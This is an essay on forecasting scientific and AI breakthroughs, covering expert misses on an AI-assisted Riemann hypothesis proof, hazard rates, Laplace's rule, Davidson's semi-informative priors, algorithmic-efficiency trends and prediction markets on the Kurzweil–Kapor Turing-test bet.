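Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the forecasts. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. These dates were late partly because some forecasters had not updated their old predictions. When someone asked a Claude model for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 per cent. That is close to what a half-life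 of 117 years implies, so it would have been a good answer in any earlier decade.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, made the most striking miss. Thirty-five days before the proof, he said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050" for a solution. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* adds that he expected the solution to involve a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics, and that he correctly expected people and machines to solve the problem together.

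Unlike Wilbur Wright, Tao had a warning. On 6 October, ten days before his forecast, OpenAI released results that included a weaker form of the hypothesis. Tim Santens, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of that result as "complete science fiction". According to Alpöge's timeline, his work on the proof started from one of the results OpenAI released that day and was finished by 16 November. So even after a large part of the surprise had happened, the best-informed people did not expect the rest.

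A few people did better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. On 20 July 2026 a writer who goes by Myk posted a story in which the hypothesis falls on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean organisations confirmed the proof. In the same story, Gödel's theorem falls the following February, which can't happen because the theorem is already proved. With enough people naming dates, somebody will be right to the day, and the rest of Myk's story is a good reason not to rely on his next forecast.

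The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Armstrong and Sotala had listed it with the Riemann hypothesis as an insight whose timing nobody could predict. Before the proof, betting markets gave it a 5 per cent chance of being settled before 2028. A week later they gave it more than 50 per cent. thezvi thinks that 5 per cent was too low and that the jump was an overreaction. That seems right, though nobody has a past rate to check it against any more.

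### Errors on both sides

No simple correction would have fixed these forecasts. Koch's estimate of 25 years was too short by a factor that is still unknown. Wilbur Wright's estimate of 50 years was about 25 times too long, and Tao's estimate of 24 years was about 250 times too long. A rule such as "experts are too optimistic, so double the time" would have improved Koch's forecast but made Wright's and Tao's worse.

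The hopeful and the sceptical errors seem to have different causes. Koch, like Kurzweil, saw instruments improving and assumed that understanding would keep pace. Wright, Poggio and Tao saw that the methods they knew would not be enough, and concluded that the answer was decades away. Poggio and Tao both said that something new had to come first, and they may have been right, but that gave them no reason to say twenty years instead of one month. Walsh made the same mistake when he went from "hard to predict" to "perhaps a century".

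Tao's record is more mixed than this one miss suggests. About a year earlier, he had predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them famous. OpenAI's release was smaller and came sooner, but it was the kind of event he had described. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had predicted in 2000 that computers would completely revolutionise research in pure mathematics "during the next century", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. These forecasts of broad change within a wide range of dates did well, unlike Tao's date for a single result.

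This fits the modest version of step 3, that nobody can reliably name the year of a breakthrough, but counts against the strong version, that even a rough range is worthless. Gowers's range was a hundred years wide, though, and a forecast that wide is not much use for settling a bet.

The conjecture data also count against trusting a long record over an expert. The rate of solutions had been steady for decades because mathematics still depended on ideas from a limited number of people. The record measured how fast they worked, so it stopped being a guide once machines could do the same job, and foreseeing that change required watching the machines. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, points out that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and that by September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own. He found it hard to imagine another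 year like that but expected one anyway, and the Riemann proof came ten weeks later.

By 2015, the Loebner contests had run for twenty-five years, and no program had won the prize for fooling the judges. A forecaster that year would have found no sign in this record that a program would pass the Turing test ten years later, as GPT-4.5 did.

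## Estimating the chance of a breakthrough without knowing its date

In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. To bet sensibly, they needed only to estimate the probability that one would, without justifying a particular date. People can often estimate the probability of an event without knowing when it will happen, so someone who fully accepts the breakthrough argument can still make a forecast.

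### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up faces a hazard rate of 5 per cent on every roll. Nobody can say which roll will produce the 1, but the chance of getting one within *m* rolls is

1 − 0.95^*m*.

This comes to 40 per cent for ten rolls and 64 per cent for twenty. The timing is as random as step 3 could require, yet the player can work out the odds exactly.

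A reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, used a 20-sided die to explain why surprise is sometimes unavoidable. The average wait for a 1 is 20 rolls, no matter how many rolls have already failed. So even just before the 1 comes up, a sensible player still expects to wait 20 more rolls.

Wilbur Wright's figure of fifty years is a little more reasonable as an average. If he thought in 1901 that flight had a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the average wait was fifty years, but there was still about one chance in twenty that it would arrive by the end of 1903. His mistake was to say that nobody would fly for fifty years, which treated the average as a minimum.

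Nobody knows the chance that an invention will arrive in a given year. Mathematicians can estimate this chance, called the hazard rate, for the solution of an open conjecture because they have solved many others. In 2002 no machine had ever passed the Turing test, so a forecaster had to estimate the rate from failures alone.

### Laplace's rule and the wager

Laplace worked out how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the same reasoning to AI.

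Suppose there is a fixed but unknown chance *p* of success each year, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Each failure makes the high values less plausible. After *n* years of failure, the average value of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2), so the chance of failing again next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If that year fails too, the chance of failing in the following one is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions for *m* years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

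*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

When Kapor and Kurzweil made their bet, 52 years had gone by since Turing's paper and 27 remained until the end of 2029. The rule gives

27/(52 + 27 + 1) = 27/80, or 34 per cent.

Kapor could therefore have defended his side of an even bet by pointing to half a century of failure, without any theory of minds or machines.

Kurzweil's 1990 forecast came after 40 years of failure. The rule gives a chance of 30/71, or 42 per cent, for a pass by 2020, the earliest date in his range, and 80/121, or 66 per cent, for a pass by 2070. That leaves 24 per cent for the fifty years in which he expected the pass. Someone who knew only the record would have thought a pass more likely before his range than within it. This strange result is a sign that something is wrong with the rule.

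### Which assumptions drive the answer

The fault lies in the starting assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely. On that assumption the average is one half, so Turing should have given a machine an even chance of passing within a year of his paper and a 91 per cent chance (10/11) of passing within ten years. Davidson raises this objection about AGI, and adds that the early figures depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With trials of one month, the ten-year chance rises to 99 per cent, and with trials of two years it falls to 83 per cent. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecaster who starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure.

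The remedy is to replace the 1 in the formula by a larger number, *c*, which makes the chance of success in the first year 1/(*c* + 1). Setting *c* to 100 gives a first-year chance of about 1 per cent, and the figure for the wager falls to

27/(52 + 27 + 100) = 27/179, or 15 per cent.

The formula also gives the year by which the chance reaches one half, since this happens when *m* equals *n* + *c*.

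| Chance of success in the first year | *c* | Chance of a pass by 2029, as of 2002 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 34% | 2055 |
| 1/50 | 49 | 21% | 2103 |
| 1/101 | 100 | 15% | 2154 |
| 1/300 | 299 | 7% | 2353 |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 2.5% | 3053 |

All five rows use the same record of failure and differ only in how hard someone thought the problem was before anyone had tried it. Reasonable people in 1950 could have disagreed enormously about that.

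The starting year of the count matters less if the first-year chance is low. One could argue that the years before 1991, when the Loebner contests began, shouldn't count, because hardly anyone was entering programs in such tests. Counting from 1991 leaves only 11 failures by 2002, which raises Laplace's estimate from 34 to 69 per cent, but raises the estimate with a low first-year chance only from 15 to 20 per cent.

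Laplace's rule also assumes that success is possible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 per cent chance that no machine can ever pass. If passing is possible, Laplace's assumption gives 52 failures in a row only a 1 in 53 chance, so the failures are strong evidence that passing is impossible, and the chance of a pass by 2029 drops from 34 to 5 per cent. With *c* at 100, the same failures are unsurprising, and the chance drops only from 15 to 13 per cent. The 34 per cent estimate is therefore much more sensitive to this doubt, and 15 per cent is the better figure for someone in 2002 who knew only the record.

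### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on how much research and computing had gone into AI and whether it had succeeded, and he asked what that person should believe.

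He calls the resulting estimates semi-informative priors. They take in a little common sense about how long difficult projects last, but nothing about how near this one is to completion. The forecaster has to choose four inputs:

- the chance of success in the first trial;
- how fast to lower that chance as failures accumulate;
- when to start counting;
- what counts as a trial.

Davidson thinks the first input matters most. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for it, with a central value of 1/300, after comparing AGI with several other kinds of project. For example, he listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, and found that half took 75 years or longer. He considers all these comparisons weak.

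Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 20 per cent. Davidson's central value gives 4 per cent if each trial is a calendar year, 8 per cent if trials are measured in years of work by researchers, and 15 per cent if they are measured by growth in the computing power used to develop AI. The last two figures are higher because he expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly. He then averaged the methods, gave 10 per cent weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

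A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" at building AGI was or how likely it was to succeed. The first trial is a fiction, but anyone who forecasts AGI has some view of how hard it is to build, and Davidson's method requires them to state that view as a number others can challenge. The more serious limitation, which he admits, is that he leaves out how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving, which many forecasters consider the most important evidence available.

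### Steady trends from small discoveries

Kurzweil had a curve for hardware but no comparable measure for software. Researchers have since begun measuring software progress by how much less computation a newer model needs to perform as well as an older one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates this by fitting scaling laws to many models and calculating how much more efficiently the newer ones use data and adjustable connections. It cites an earlier study in which the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, which halves the requirement in less than five months. The computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.7-fold a year, by Kurzweil's own figure of sixteen months per doubling.

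Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms and not just from more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He added that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Better algorithms come from ideas, and even if those ideas arrive unpredictably, their combined effect can follow a curve. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as fast as they can. In an article on what AI research agents cost, The Decoder reports that the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and spring 2026. The 33-fold gain came in 82 steps, averaging about 4.4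 per cent each.

Nobody could have predicted when any one of these steps would come. Two of the most active contributors told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. But if the steps arrive at random at a constant average rate, the time taken by a long series of them is predictable, as in Kurzweil's comparison of research to a gas. For 82 steps, the standard deviation is about 11 per cent of the expected total time. Someone who knew the average rate and size of the steps could have predicted that the 33-fold gain would take about two years, and would typically have been wrong by less than three months. If a few of the steps are much larger than the rest, the time needed for a given gain is harder to predict.

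Gains on a real frontier model are harder to measure than gains in a contest with fixed rules. Davidson (2026) points out that many ideas help large models more than small ones (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In his invented example, a design is 1.1 times as efficient as its rival in a small training run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Part of a sixfold yearly gain may therefore come from using existing ideas on bigger computers, and the gain could shrink if computers stopped getting bigger.

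Even a perfectly steady trend in efficiency would not give a date for passing the Turing test, because a forecaster also has to know what level of efficiency passing requires. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, charts the falling loss of its models and concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reprints a comment in which Yudkowsky goes further and says that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

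### When the trend breaks

OpenAI's chart is also the best recent example of a trend that changed without warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

At the start of 2026 the loss was roughly 0.9. The earlier trend, which had held for more than three years and reflected many people's work, would have brought it to 0.76 around 2032. OpenAI reached that level within the year, five years earlier than a forecaster relying on the trend would have expected. Pachocki says this was when OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

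Pachocki attributes the break mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and says that automation of research played a smaller part. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, similarly says that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the ideas may have arrived fairly steadily, even though OpenAI applied them in a burst. People inside the company could have foreseen the jump, but outsiders could see only the flat line. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

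The flat stretch was also misleading because the models improved a good deal in ways that loss doesn't measure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Much of the difference came from this later training. GPT-4.5, the model that passed the test in San Diego, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. No single curve could have ranked these models correctly on both general ability and text prediction, and nobody knows which of the two better predicts success in a Turing test.

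Trends in AI capability have also changed pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step, and that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of the four measures it examines followed a straight line throughout.

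Extrapolation can also overestimate progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's internal data with well-known charts of how long a task AI can complete. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than the charts implied. Naam mainly objects to the inference from tidy benchmark problems to ordinary work. Predicting the outcome of the Long Bet from rising scores on five-minute tests requires a similar inference.

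The breaks also matter for Laplace's rule, which assumes the same chance of success every year. METR attributes 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is under half, because the company would also have bought more computing power for its experiments. On either account, laboratories now do far more research in a year than they did in 2002. Counting calendar years treats 1955 and 2026 as equal attempts, so it almost certainly understates the chance of success today.

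### What forecasters expect of the Long Bet

By late 2025, 75 years had passed since Turing's paper, and no machine had passed the test under the rules of the Long Bet. With four full years left, Laplace's rule gives Kurzweil a 4/80, or 5 per cent, chance of winning, and the version with *c* at 100 gives him 2 per cent. Forecasters who could examine the machines thought his chances were much higher.

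| Question | Site | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI win the Long Bet before 2030? | Metaculus | October 2025 | 85% |
| The same question | Manifold | November 2025 | 55% |
| Will Kurzweil win the bet? | Manifold | July 2025 | 60% |
| When will an AI pass a long, informed, adversarial test? | Metaculus | February 2025 | Median December 2028 |
| The same question | Metaculus | October 2025 | Median May 2029 |
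| When will an AI be able to pass a high-quality test? | Manifold | December 2025 | Mean 2032 |
| The same question | Manifold | May 2026 | Mean 2046 |

The 85 per cent comes from 525 people who answered Barnett's question on Metaculus. If the chance of winning were the same every year, that forecast would imply a hazard rate of about 37 per cent a year. This is higher than Laplace's 5 per cent because of what the forecasters knew about language models, including the results in San Diego.

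People betting play money on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* put the same question at 55 per cent. The two groups had seen the same models, so they probably disagreed about how the bet would end as well as what machines can do.

Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, and no other Turing test counts, however convincing. For Kurzweil to win a contested bet, a good enough model has to exist, somebody has to enter it, and it has to beat human competitors under rules that even a perfect imitator could easily fail. The market price can therefore be well below the chance that a good enough model will exist. If that chance is 90 per cent by 2029, a price of 55 per cent implies about a 60 per cent chance that such a model would also win officially.

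Commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which despite its title asks about a high-quality Turing test, raise the same difficulties. One asks whether anyone has planned a test. Another is certain that no company will ever train a model to lie as well as the test requires, and that under a strict reading of the rules Kurzweil should therefore lose unless Kapor concedes. The worry about training seems exaggerated. In San Diego, a written prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 pose as a person, and GPT-5.2 could write such a prompt for itself, though neither model had to keep up the pretence for two hours with each judge.

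The mean date in that market moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May, while the models kept improving. Part of the explanation is that the site reports an average, which a few bets on very late years can pull far beyond the median. When the average stood at 2031, a commenter added up the prices and found a 62 per cent chance of a pass by 2029. But a few late bets can't explain a mean of 2046. If traders expected either a pass around 2030 or none until the market's last year, about 2050, they were giving the later outcome a probability of roughly 80 per cent. It seems unlikely that they lost that much confidence in the models in five months. More likely, they doubted that anyone would run a test strict enough to settle the question, or too few of them were trading to correct a bad price.

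The Metaculus question about the long, informed, adversarial test depends less on the two bettors and their committee. Its median forecast slipped by five months, from 4 December 2028 in February 2025 to 10 May 2029 in October 2025, and GPT-4.5's pass became public during that time. In October, forecasters gave even odds that the date would fall between November 2026 and October 2033. The estimated wait shrank slightly, from about 46 months to 43, so the later median doesn't indicate growing doubt. With a constant hazard rate, the median date moves a month later for every month that passes without success, just as the player with the 20-sided die always expects to need another 20 rolls.

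### From "cannot be timed" to "not soon"

Many sceptics, including Walsh, have gone from saying that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come to saying that it is a long way off. Yudkowsky argued against this step in his 2017 essay. He wrote that to know AGI is decades away, one would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people are unlikely to know that until the work is nearly finished. Someone who says "fifty years" often means only "I don't see how to do it", and people feel much the same way whether the invention is fifty years away or two.

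One of Yudkowsky's examples is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later Fermi built a reactor in Chicago that sustained one. Yudkowsky adds that success depends on what the best-informed people know, so anyone outside the leading project should expect to be even more surprised. His examples show that an expert's sense of a problem's difficulty can be a poor guide to when it will be solved, though they may be unrepresentative because people remember embarrassing forecasts.

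Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two people tentatively named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 per cent. Within months a new result reached about 70, which was still below the forecast limit but much closer to it. Yudkowsky argued that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years shouldn't be confident about what it will be unable to do in ten.

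Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers that gives some support to the suspicion that long estimates have little basis. Asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave even odds of this within 44 years. When the question was about every *occupation*, the figure was 121 years. Commenters on the essay suggest a partial explanation. The researchers asked about occupations had first estimated dates for a series of particular jobs, and may have wanted their last answer to come well after the others. Still, a 77-year difference that depends on the order and wording of the questions suggests that the researchers had no firm belief about timing.

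An example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell shows that "not soon", even when true, is a weak reason for doing nothing. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. The example concerns a known date, so it doesn't show that AGI is near.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that not knowing the date doesn't make an early one likely either. Yudkowsky thinks the best forecasters of past inventions probably said that the invention could come tomorrow or could take decades. Hazard rates of 1 per cent and 20 per cent a year both fit that description, but the first gives a 10 per cent chance of success within ten years and the second gives 89 per cent. A commenter who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did made a similar complaint. The lack of any sign that a laboratory has the answer is weak evidence that none does, even though one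 might have it secretly.

In 2002, a forecaster who knew only the record of failure would have put the chance of a pass within five years at 9 per cent by Laplace's rule and 3 per cent with *c* at 100. For a pass within fifty years, the figures would have been 49 and 25 per cent. The long run of failures was therefore enough, without other knowledge, to infer that a pass was unlikely in the next five years. Someone who had thought the problem very hard from the start could also defend a bet against a pass in the next fifty, but no one had grounds to be certain of that outcome.

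A stronger sceptical argument is that several ideas are missing and must come in sequence. Suppose each idea has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any year once people start looking for it. If one is missing, the chance of success within five years is 23 per cent. If two are missing, and the search for the second can begin only in the year after the first arrives, it is 2 per cent. This is a reason to expect a delay, but it requires knowing how many ideas remain. Davidson tried models with several steps and found that after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of those from his simple model. This is because a forecaster who cannot count the remaining steps has to allow that only one is left. Deutsch, who was deeply sceptical about the methods of 2012, thought that there might be only one idea missing.
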